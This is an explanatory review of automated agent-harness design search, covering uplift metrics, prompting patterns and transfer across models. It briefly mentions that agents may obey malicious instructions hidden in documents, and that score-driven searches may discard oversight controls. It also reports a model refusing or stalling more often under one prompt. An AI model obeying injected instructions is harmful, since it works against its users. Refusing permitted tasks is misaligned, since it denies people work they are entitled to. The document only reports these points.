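# Whether automated agent design search keeps its value as base models improve

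## What is agent design search, and what would it mean for it to keep its value?

Automated agent design search uses one language model to write, test and select the software that surrounds another. This software includes the instructions the second model receives, the tools it can use, the record of its earlier steps, and the code that controls when it is called again and when it stops. Engineers have mostly written such software by hand. In design search, a model and a scoring program do this work, and can try dozens of versions in a few hours.

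Laboratories release stronger models every few months. A design that a search found for one model may correct weaknesses that the next model does not have. It may also supply something that no model has on its own, such as a way to run code. Whether design search keeps its value as models improve depends on which of these its designs mostly do. It also depends on what "value" means, because people use the word for several claims, and an experiment can support one while counting against another.

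### Base model and harness

A base model is the language model itself, with fixed weights. It takes in text and outputs text, keeps no memory between calls, and stops after one answer (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). It can output a command, but other software has to run it. The harness is that other software, made up of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the base model. Usage varies. Hugging Face separates the "scaffolding" (prompts, tool descriptions, output format) from the harness in a narrow sense (the loop that calls the model), but notes that for products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. Many papers use "scaffold", "workflow" or "agentic system" instead. The broad sense suits design search because a search may change any of these parts.

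The small coding agent mini-swe-agent shows how the parts fit together. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes its loop. The first message contains the task, such as a bug report. The model issues one command in Bash, the usual command language of Linux systems. The harness runs the command and appends the command and its output to the conversation, which the model reads before issuing the next one. At the end, the agent submits a patch, a file of changes to the code. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and acting a ReAct loop. According to *Turbo Harness* (2026), the prompt tells the model to inspect the code, edit it and verify the fix. The experiments in that paper also cut the agent off after 40 steps or $3. The central part of the agent takes about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven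 coding agents, sketches a harness that adds separate tools for reading and editing files, automatic loading of a project's notes, and a routine that drops the middle of a long conversation to make room.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always measures a model and a harness together. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, run every model on one of their leaderboards in mini-swe-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. An older edition of the mini-swe-agent page gives 65% on the benchmark's Verified set with Claude Sonnet 4, and the current edition gives 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. The harness changed version in between but stayed about as small, so most of those nine points probably come from the model.

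### The search loop

A design search has two roles, which the same model or different models can fill. The proposer writes new harnesses, and the executor runs inside a harness and does the tasks. The harness that the search returns is called the searched design.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, named the field and introduced one of its first complete methods, Meta Agent Search. This method varies Python code, whereas most earlier methods varied only the wording of prompts. The researchers supply a framework of under 100 lines that handles calls to the model, and the proposer writes a single function that receives a task and returns an answer. In principle, the search could find any harness that a programmer could write.

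1. The researchers fill an archive with known harnesses, the seeds. One seed is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the executor to reason step by step. Another is self-consistency (CoT-SC in papers), which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer.
2. The proposer reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, writes the code for it, and reviews its own draft twice for novelty and mistakes.
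3. The executor runs the new harness on a small group of tasks, the search set. If the code crashes, the proposer receives the error message and has up to five attempts at a repair.
4. The program adds the harness and its score to the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. After 25 or 30 rounds the search stops, and the researchers pick the best harnesses from the archive.

Scores on a small search set are noisy, so the highest score among 30 candidates overstates, on average, how well the winner performs. Researchers therefore test the winner on held-out tasks, which the search did not use. For most subjects, Hu and colleagues searched on 128 questions and tested on 800. *SoL-Pi* (2026), in its review of later methods, warns that overlap between search and test tasks makes gains look larger than they are.

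The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the executor was GPT-3.5 and the proposer was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On DROP, a reading test scored out of 100, the searched design reached 79.4, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed harness. On MGSM, which tests school mathematics in several languages, it reached 53.4% against 39.0%. The gains on general knowledge and graduate science were 3.7 and 3.0 points, with overlapping error margins. A run cost $300 to $500. The mathematics result also varied considerably with the starting point. A second search that began with an empty archive reached 67.5%, fourteen points above the seeded run. Hu and colleagues suspect that the lack of ready-made patterns led to more varied exploration. With only one reported figure for each condition, however, luck is hard to rule out.

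*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the loop but changed what the proposer can see. The proposer in Meta Agent Search saw the code and scores of earlier attempts, and Hu and colleagues left the reading of run logs to future work. Meta-Harness stores each candidate's source code, scores and execution traces (the full record of prompts, commands and outputs) in a folder. One evaluation can produce ten million tokens (word fragments) of these records, far too many for a single prompt, so the proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, that searches the folders with ordinary terminal tools. In one logged run it opened a median of 82 files per round. A short check throws out candidates that do not load, and a typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. When cost matters as well as accuracy, the search returns every harness that no other beats on both.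 *WHALE* (2026) has a single objective. It scores each harness by its average reward over the search set, with one attempt per task, and returns the highest-scoring one.

The traces appear to help the proposer a great deal. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the proposer on a text classification task. When the proposer saw only code and scores, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding written summaries of the runs gave 34.9%, and full traces gave 50.0%.

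Their log of a search on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the proposer used this material. The search began from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-made harness that scored 64.4% in this run. The proposer's first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug but also rewrote the prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In round three the proposer noted that both failures shared the new prompt wording, which had led the executor to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and got 63.3%. The next three candidates also scored below the starting harness: one changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, one edited the prompt again, and one made the harness wait for new terminal output before calling the model. In round seven the proposer left the existing code alone and added one command that runs before the model's first turn and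 lists the operating system, installed programming languages, package managers and files present. That candidate was the best of the run. The command saves the executor two to four turns of looking around.

A search on a coding agent works the same way. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* uses mini-swe-agent as its seed, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) lets a candidate inspect the agent's state at any step, return feedback before accepting a submission, or replace the submitted patch. The model's sampling settings stay the same for all candidates.

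Components like these are open to absorption, which means that a stronger model does by itself what the component used to make it do, so the component stops helping. For example, a harness that requires a check before submission adds little to a model that already checks its work. Reasoning-trained models are the most likely to absorb a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, because reinforcement learning has taught them to work through a problem at length before answering. A terminal tool is harder to absorb, because a model can't execute commands by reasoning alone.

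### Measuring uplift

To measure what a searched design adds, let S(h, M) be the average score of model M in harness h on some set of tasks, and let h0 be a plain starting harness. The uplift of h is then

U(h, M) = S(h, M) − S(h0, M)

Both terms use the same model and the same tasks, so a general improvement in the model does not count as uplift. The formula does not fix the choice of h0, however, and that choice can reverse a trend. On TerminalBench-2, the Meta-Harness design scored 37.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.4% with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Its uplift over Terminus-KIRA shrinks from 3.9 points with Haiku to 1.7 with Opus, but its uplift over Terminus 2, the simpler harness that comes with the benchmark, grows from 9.3 points to 13.5. Neither comparison is strong evidence. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so 1.7 points is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues,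 who treated the benchmark as a contest for the best score, searched and tested on the same 89. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) instead splits the benchmark, letting its agents work on 36 of the tasks and keeping a separate test set of matched difficulty.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses a deliberately bare h0, with a two-sentence system prompt, one Bash tool and no advice about testing or verification. Any such advice in the searched design must therefore have come from the search. A bare h0 also makes uplift look large, because the uplift includes gains from rules that any competent engineer would have written at the start.

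Uplift also depends on M. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared search harnesses on twelve model-problem pairs. No harness improved results on every problem for a given model, or for every model on a given problem. A claim that a design "adds five points" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the tasks.

### Three claims about lasting value

Suppose a team ran a search with a model M1 and got the design h1. A stronger model M2 then came out, and running the search again with M2 would give a design h2.

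Frozen transfer means running h1 unchanged with M2. The old design still helps if U(h1, M2) is above zero. Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both report such gains. Frozen transfer needs no new search, and it is what matters to anyone who wants to keep using a finished product.

Re-search means running the design search again for the new model. It is worthwhile if U(h2, M2) is above zero and h2 beats h1 on the new model by enough to cover the cost of the second search. Re-search can be worthwhile even where frozen transfer fails completely. In that case, the search method remains useful even though each design it produces goes stale.

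The remaining claim compares the search with test-time scaling, which means using more compute on each task, for instance by sampling several answers, without changing the model or the harness. Searched designs often use a lot of compute themselves. The best design that Hu and colleagues found for ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, drafts five programs, gathers comments on each from a simulated human reviewer and three simulated experts, revises each draft three times, and asks for a final decision. Counting the model calls in its code gives up to 41 per puzzle, while the self-consistency baseline drew five samples. A higher score for the searched design may come from its structure or from the extra calls, up to 36 per puzzle, and the comparison does not show which. For the claim to hold, h2 has to beat the plain harness when both use the same compute. The "Best-of-N" control in Meta-Harness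 does not test this, because it samples many independent harnesses rather than many answers.

Any estimate of the search's value should also include its cost. A $300 search adds 30 cents per task if the agent runs a thousand tasks, and 0.03 cents per task if it runs a million.

The following scores are invented, in percent of tasks solved, to show how the three claims come apart.

| Invented example | Older model M1 | Newer model M2 |
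|---|---|---|
| Plain harness h0 | 40 | 70 |
| h1, found with M1 | 60 | 72 |
| h2, found with M2 | not run | 80 |
| h0 with several answers per task, at the same compute as the model's own searched design | 50 | 83 |

With the older model, the search added 20 points and beat extra sampling by 10. With the newer model, three teams could give different but accurate reports. A team that only tried its old design (frozen transfer) would gain 2 points and report that the value had nearly gone. A team that searched again (re-search) would gain 10 points over the plain harness and 8 over the old design, and would report that design search still works. A team that spent the same compute on extra samples would get 83%, three points more than the new design, and would see no reason to search.

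Experiments can separate the first two claims by testing every model with every design. *CHART* (2026) did this for a model at three stages of training. It ran a Meta-Harness search at each stage, then tested every model with every resulting harness on a shopping task, eight times per combination. Some combinations pair a model with the harness found for it, and the others measure frozen transfer. The least trained model dropped to 0.316 with a prompt found for a later stage, because the prompt pushed it to do several things in parallel, which it could not yet do. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 10.2 points before training and 2 to 4 points after. However, *CHART* trained its models to tolerate changes of harness, so ordinary model upgrades may not narrow the gap in the same way.

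### Points, errors and headroom

In the invented example the uplift from a fresh search fell from 20 points to 10, which looks like a loss of half its value. But the older model failed 60% of tasks in the plain harness, and the searched design removed a third of those failures. The newer model failed 30%, and its searched design also removed a third. Headroom is the share of tasks that a model with a plain harness still fails, 1 − S(h0, M) when scores run from 0 to 1, and it is the most that any harness could add. The share of errors removed is

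U(h, M) / (1 − S(h0, M))

If that share stays constant, the uplift in points shrinks in proportion to the headroom. A shrinking uplift on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of absorption, since it would appear even if harnesses were as good as ever at repairing failures. On TerminalBench-2, for example, the uplift over Terminus-KIRA is 3.9 points for Haiku and 1.7 for Opus, but both amount to roughly 6 or 7% of the remaining failures. Over Terminus 2, the shares are 13% for Haiku and 36% for Opus.

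The share of errors removed becomes unreliable when a model already solves nearly every task. If it solves 98 of 100, one lucky success halves its errors. Both measures are still useful, because the gain in points shows how many more tasks get done and the share of errors removed shows whether the search still fixes the remaining failures.

Headroom is also only an upper limit on what a search can gain. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) ran a search for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a later version of TerminalBench, where the model already solved 70.8% of tasks in Terminus 2. The best of ten candidates only equalled that score, and the others scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. *Task-CoEvolve* attributes this to the model and the benchmark, arguing that stronger models need less scaffolding. But the search may also have been too short. It tried only ten candidates, with 29.2% of the tasks still unsolved, and the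 winning idea in the Meta-Harness log came only after six failures in a row. *MemoHarness* (2026) likewise found smaller gains on a coding benchmark where the model already solved most problems.

How much of the headroom a harness can reach depends on why the remaining tasks fail. Some tasks may be broken. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the fault is most often in the task. Other tasks need knowledge that the model lacks. Hu and colleagues offered this as the reason for their small gains in science, and they expected the limit to ease as models learn more. If so, a harness could help with more of these tasks as models improve. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* roughly estimates the reachable part before any search. It runs mini-swe-agent, as an example of careful human design, and takes that agent's margin over the bare harness as a sign of how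 many failures a harness can fix. The estimate depends on how good the human design is, and a search may find repairs that the human designers missed.

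## What happened to hand-designed prompting patterns?

Human designers started several years before the search programs did. From 2022 on, they published dozens of prompting techniques, some of which raised benchmark scores by ten points or more. Several of these techniques make no measurable difference to newer models' scores, and a few lower them. Sceptics of design search cite this record to argue that better models should also make designs found by search redundant, since those designs contain many of the same techniques.

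### Four patterns, and what training did to them

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A language model produces text one token at a time, so without those steps it has to give a number before writing out any of the arithmetic. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, illustrate this with a word problem about mixing two drinks. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, first answered 16 litres, reached the correct answer of 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16. Mathstral 7B, a model tuned for mathematics, worked through the steps without being asked to and got 15.

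*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) put worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. A later version of the technique only added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Even in the 2022 paper, the benefit was expected to be largest for big models on hard, multi-step problems where increasing model size had brought little progress.

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt. The examples can demonstrate a way of reasoning, show the output format, and clarify an ambiguous task. A better model may no longer need to be shown how to reason, but it may still need examples to tell what the user wants.

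Self-consistency, the majority vote over N sampled answers y₁ to y_N, can be written as

ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

Voting over repeated samples works when the correct answer is the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors scatter over many values, a large enough vote will still find the correct answer. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, adding samples makes the wrong result almost certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early success on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

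Self-reflection asks the model to criticise its own draft and revise it, as in the ARC design found by Hu and colleagues. The revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these outcomes "rescue" and "regression" when a method overrules a vote. A method with six rescues and four regressions per hundred questions gains only two points. As a model's first drafts improve, there are fewer wrong answers to rescue and more right ones to spoil.

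Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems trains models to work step by step without being prompted to. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Attempts that split up the problem, recheck a sum or abandon a failing approach tend to succeed more often, so the model learns to do these things more often without anyone having to describe a good attempt. After this training, adding "think step by step" to a prompt is redundant. Reflection prompts are partly redundant too, since the model can draft, question and revise within one long answer. The training doesn't replace voting, which needs several independent answers and something outside the model to count them.

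### What the patterns add to newer models

An early test compared GPT-4 using Medprompt, a harness that Microsoft researchers had built for it, with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning-trained release. Medprompt looked up similar solved questions, showed them to the model with reasoning that GPT-4 had written, and took a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. Given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0% and cost less to run. It also scored higher on a Japanese licensing exam held after o1's training data ended (98.2% against 92.7%), so memorised questions probably don't explain the result.

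A new model without a harness can beat an old model with one, even if the harness would help both. The more informative part of the study tested Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview. Five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and across the other benchmarks examples were neutral or harmful on average. A more detailed task description helped slightly. Voting helped on every benchmark, and so did telling the model to reason for longer. Both models are now old, but later work has mostly found the same split between what helps and what doesn't.

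The largest of the later comparisons, by Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) in *ReasonLab*, covered eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with one answer per question and the same answer-extraction code throughout. Eight of the models, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, ran without a reasoning mode. These averaged 48.3% when the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer, and five techniques that ask for reasoning added 3.9 to 4.7 points. The differences among the five were not significant. Asking for a plan first, or for similar questions with solutions, worked no better than "Let me think step by step".

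Four other models (two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models) reasoned by default. None of the five techniques changed their accuracy by more than 0.51 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Lack of room to improve probably doesn't explain this, because average accuracy was below 70% on six of the ten benchmarks. Switching reasoning on could improve accuracy much more than any prompt, adding 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

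The comparison has two weaknesses. The reasoning and non-reasoning models differed in more than their training for reasoning. Preet and colleagues also left the large commercial reasoning models out of the comparison of techniques because they could not hold those services' settings fixed.

A prompt whose average effect is near zero can still help some models and hurt others. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), a chain-of-thought prompt improved the results of GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini refused to offer a solution or asked for clarification far more often with the prompt. On *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a set of quantum programming exercises, 16 models had average pass rates of 55.4% with a plain prompt, 56.3% with chain-of-thought and 57.8% with five examples. Two reasoning-tuned models,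 GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with chain-of-thought prompts, while GPT-5.5 gained little from examples. Reasoning prompts have therefore lost most of their value on average, but engineers can't assume they have no effect on a particular model and task.

#### Examples and rules that get in the way

Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral solved 83.8% of problems when the prompt contained only the problem, and at most 74.2% when it also contained solutions from the dataset. Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own earlier solutions, so most of the loss seems to come from making the model imitate an unfamiliar style. "Let's think step by step", which imposes no style, still added 2.3 points for Mathstral and 14.1 for Llama, which had no special training in reasoning. These are models of seven or eight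 billion parameters from 2024, so the contrast between them is more useful than the exact figures.

The decline also varies by model family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested older and newer models on 195 Python programming tasks, three times each. Adding two examples to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks on average, but GPT-4o only about two more. The Qwen family showed the reverse, with Qwen2 solving four fewer tasks when given examples and Qwen2.5 about two more. A prompt that included wrong explanations as a warning, alongside the right ones, still helped the newer GPT model, which solved about eight more tasks, compared with seven more for the older one. Differences of a few tasks could easily be noise, and none of the six models was reasoning-trained. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a better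 model may also become better at using what a harness gives it.

If the plain starting harness contains worked examples that hold a newer model back, some of the uplift claimed for a search may come merely from deleting them. Pushkin and colleagues raise the same problem for new prompting methods in general, since developers still use few-shot prompts as a standard baseline.

Detailed rules may harm stronger models in a similar way. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tests a prompt that forbids outside knowledge and common sense. In one GSM8K problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75. The strict prompt prevented this double counting. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with the strict prompt and 93% with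 the ordinary one. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the strict prompt and 96.4% with the ordinary one, which Khan attributes to the model taking the rules too literally. The evidence is thin because Khan ran each problem once, the GPT-4o lead is four problems, and the paper labels GPT-5 with a date ten months before that model's release.

#### Voting

Voting has held up better, although its benefit can look small in percentage points. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled up to 15 answers per problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model pick the most consistent one. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 98% to 99.6% at about 15 times the cost. Loo calls this wasteful, and for most uses it would be, but the extra samples removed 80% of the remaining errors. There were at most ten errors to begin with, so the result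 is weak evidence about harder tasks.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used a better design, comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Both modes use identical weights, so differences in training cannot affect the comparison. The paper tested two model sizes on five benchmarks, with eight answers to each problem, and checked the results against other model families.

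With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Voting works less well when wrong answers agree, and voting over eight samples on MATH-500 added fewer points for reasoning models (1.1) than for non-reasoning models (3.5). But reasoning models also had less room to improve, and both groups gained almost exactly a quarter of the points available to them. On the other four benchmarks, which left more room for improvement, reasoning models gained a larger share (16% against 9%). These are open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the shares may differ for the largest systems.

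Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Automated design searches can easily produce refinements of this kind.

More samples do not always help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that small models sometimes did worse on hard science questions with a vote over 64 samples than with a single sample. Althoubi, reviewing this line of work, reports that voting lowered two models' accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems in one graduate science test. Voting can hurt on most problems and still raise the average. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on one problem and 10% of the time on each of two others, where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. A single sample would average 27% over the three problems,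 while a large vote would get the first right and the other two wrong, for an average of 33%.

### The argument from precedent

A blog essay for engineers, *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, extends this history to the whole harness. It predicts that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models". In 2024, engineers commonly had one model call write a plan, another carry out each step and a third reflect on the result. Newer models plan, act and revise within a single run. The essay describes a similar change for multi-agent systems, elaborate memory layers and wrappers that simplify a tool for the model.

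The essay's best example is a research agent by the engineer Lance Martin. In 2024 models could not call tools reliably, so Martin fixed the procedure in code. One call divided a report into sections, parallel workers researched and wrote them, and a last step joined them. By 2025 models could call tools, and Martin rebuilt the system around several agents but kept the parallel writing. The sections no longer fitted together, and the report improved when he moved all the writing into a single final step. The parallel writing, a workaround from the older system, had caused the failure, much as old examples did for Mathstral. This is one engineer's experience, though, and the essay has no controlled comparison of harness components across model generations.

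Applied to design search, the argument is that the designs found by search consist largely of patterns like these, so training will absorb them as it absorbed the reasoning prompts. Some evidence supports the premise. Meta Agent Search starts from such patterns, its best ARC design combines several of them, and later searches have rediscovered self-consistency.

The argument draws on Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observes that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human knowledge. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same some twenty years later. Statistical methods outperformed knowledge-based ones in speech recognition,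 and neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision. On this reading, a better-trained model will overtake a planner-and-critic harness because the harness also builds in human understanding.

But Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also side with his essay. They expect automatically discovered harnesses to replace hand-designed ones, as learned features replaced hand-designed features in vision. They see design search as the general method that will replace the human knowledge in hand-written harnesses.

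Both readings are fair, because one concerns the searched design and the other concerns the search procedure. A searched design is fixed and fitted to one model's weaknesses, and Sutton's history gives no reason to expect it to last. The search procedure can run again with the next model. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. The essay therefore counts against reusing an old design unchanged on a new model, and somewhat in favour of searching again.

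Four examples from other fields don't show that repeating a design search will be worthwhile. Reinforcement learning is also a general method that uses computation, and it is another way to get the same improvements. Developers can even train a model on the records of its runs inside a harness. Chess and Go programs also had exact results from as many games as the hardware could play, whereas a design search has a noisy score on a limited set of tasks, and typical runs test only tens of candidates. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a search keeps improving with more computation.

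### Which components training can replace

The argument from precedent is strongest for components that resemble the prompting patterns that faded. Reasoning prompts lost their value because they asked the model to work in a way that training can teach. Other components give the model something that training cannot put into its weights, such as the contents of a file a user created this morning.

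| Component | What it supplies | Can training replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reason, plan or check | A way of working | Largely |
| Worked examples | A way of working, a format, details of the task | Yes for the way of working, no for details that the task leaves unstated |
| Several samples and a vote | More attempts | Only indirectly, by leaving fewer errors for the vote to fix |
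| Terminal, search engine, code interpreter | Actions and their results | No, but a better model may need simpler tools |
| Project notes, memory of earlier sessions | Facts that are not in the weights | No, but a better model may need less machinery to use them |
| Tests, validators, permission limits | Evidence or control from outside the model | No, but a better model may trigger them less often |

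The lower rows fit the measurements so far, though researchers have tested them less. Nori and colleagues found little use for examples with o1-preview, but still described fetching information from the web and databases as an essential way to improve such models further. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* treats running a program and further reasoning by the same model as separate ways to challenge a vote. The distinction matters when all of the model's samples share an error, because a program's output can contradict the error, while the model may repeat it if it only reasons further.

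Even *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* keeps part of the harness: permission lists, approval steps, audit logs and a way to stop the agent. These remain because an agent working on real systems may misread its task or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. They limit harm but may not raise a benchmark score, so a search that maximises the score may not find or keep them.

The essay also describes a case where stored information mattered. Letta Code, a harness built around long-term memory, scored 59.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark that rewards memory, while Claude Code, the harness from the model's own developer, scored 41.6%. With GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini 3, however, Letta Code came close to the developers' own harnesses without beating them. These figures, which Letta reported itself, show that a strong model can still gain from a harness that supplies what the task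 needs, but not that the harness needs an elaborate memory. Anthropic's harness for long-running agents, which the essay also describes, uses only a list of features, a progress file and the project's version history.

Tools can shrink in the same way. The essay describes a browser-control harness of about 600 lines in which the model writes any functions it is missing. When the agent needed to upload a file and had no function for it, it wrote one using the browser's low-level commands. The model could write the wrapper functions itself, but it still depended on the connection to the browser.

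Many components combine a habit with a resource. A better-trained model will run the tests before submitting without being told to, but it still needs a test program and a machine to run it on. The list of installed software that won in the Meta-Harness log is also mixed. It contains facts about one machine that no model could know in advance, but any model with a terminal can look them up, so the list mainly saves turns. If a stronger model needs fewer turns to explore the machine, or rarely runs out of turns, that saving will raise its score by less, even though the information is just as necessary.

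## Do designs found with one model help a stronger one?

A team that can keep its design when it changes models has to pay for only one search. Researchers who build search programs disagree about how often this will work. Lee and colleagues expect the strategies in their harnesses to be reusable with other models, "including future, stronger ones". *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a harness tuned for one model often underperforms with another and needs adapting. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly presents automated search partly as a way to refit a harness after a change of model.

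Researchers test frozen transfer by running the new executor model in both the old design and the plain harness. The plain-harness score also shows whether the new model is stronger than the old one on these tasks. In many of the experiments it isn't, so those experiments show that a design can work with a different model, but not that it can work with a better one.

### From GPT-3.5 to the other models of 2024

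Hu and colleagues ran an early test on the ARC puzzles. They took the three designs with the highest test scores from a search that used GPT-3.5 as the executor, and ran them unchanged with Claude Haiku, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet on 60 puzzles over five runs. The table gives the percentage solved. Self-Refine is a hand-designed self-reflection harness.

| Harness | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
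|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Searched: Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Searched: Hierarchical Committee | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Searched: Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The designs improved on chain-of-thought prompting by more with the two stronger models than with GPT-3.5. Dynamic Memory and Refinement added 6.7 points for GPT-3.5, 19.3 for GPT-4 and 23.0 for Claude Sonnet. It also removed a larger share of the errors, 23% for GPT-4 and 31% for Claude Sonnet, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 probably gained less because it was too weak at these puzzles to benefit much from feedback, whereas a model that gets close to the answer can use a second attempt.

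The searched designs compare less favourably with Self-Refine, a simple harness that scored 39.3% with Claude Sonnet, about the same as two of the three designs. The design with the highest GPT-3.5 score came last of the three with every other model. Their GPT-3.5 scores were nearly tied, with error margins of about four points, so a team would have had no reason to pick the design that later did best. A team that kept only the top GPT-3.5 scorer would have gained nothing over Self-Refine after moving to Claude Sonnet.

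Hu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the models' abilities. In their account, GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and revising answers, so it benefited from an elaborate feedback procedure, while the better models did best with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. This is an early sign of absorption within the designs, although they still helped overall. All four models are now old, and none was trained to reason.

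### Newer models, but weaker ones

Lee and colleagues tested transfer with a harness for olympiad mathematics that looks up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones and shows the model their solutions. Their search used 250 problems and produced 109 versions of the harness over 40 rounds. They chose one version based on its results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and ran it on 200 new problems with three attempts at each.

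GPT-5.4-nano improved from 23.0% to 31.7%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 28.6% to 34.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 28.8% to 30.4%. Gemini 3 Flash started at 42.6% and gained about four points, judging by the reported average. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 47.6% to 50.6%. Only the other four models were new to the harness, because Lee and colleagues had used GPT-OSS-20B to choose it, although they describe all five as held out. Those four gained about five points on average, compared with three for GPT-OSS-20B.

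The design clearly helped models other than GPT-OSS-20B, the one used to select it. But GPT-OSS-20B had the highest plain score of the five, so the experiment shows transfer to models that are weaker at this task. The GPT-5.4 models are newer, but these small versions solved far fewer of the problems.

Most of the gain that carried over came from access to solved problems, which any harness could supply with ordinary retrieval. The searched design added 4.7 points on average, while BM25, a standard keyword-search method, added 3.4 using the same collection of solved problems. The retrieval rules that the search discovered therefore added about 1.3 points over BM25. Another standard method, which finds problems by similarity of meaning and shows the five closest, added 4.0. It beat the searched design on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 37.1% to 34.9%, but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini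 and GPT-OSS-20B, whereas the searched design improved every model.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on TerminalBench-2. They used GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting for every role in the search, starting from a harness that contained only a shell tool. After ten rounds they froze the best design and ran it with models from three other developers.

| Executor | Plain harness | Searched design | Uplift | Share of errors removed |
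|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 high, used in the search | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 8% |

They also tried GPT-5.4 at the "medium" and "xhigh" reasoning settings. Each gained 2.3 points, or about two of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

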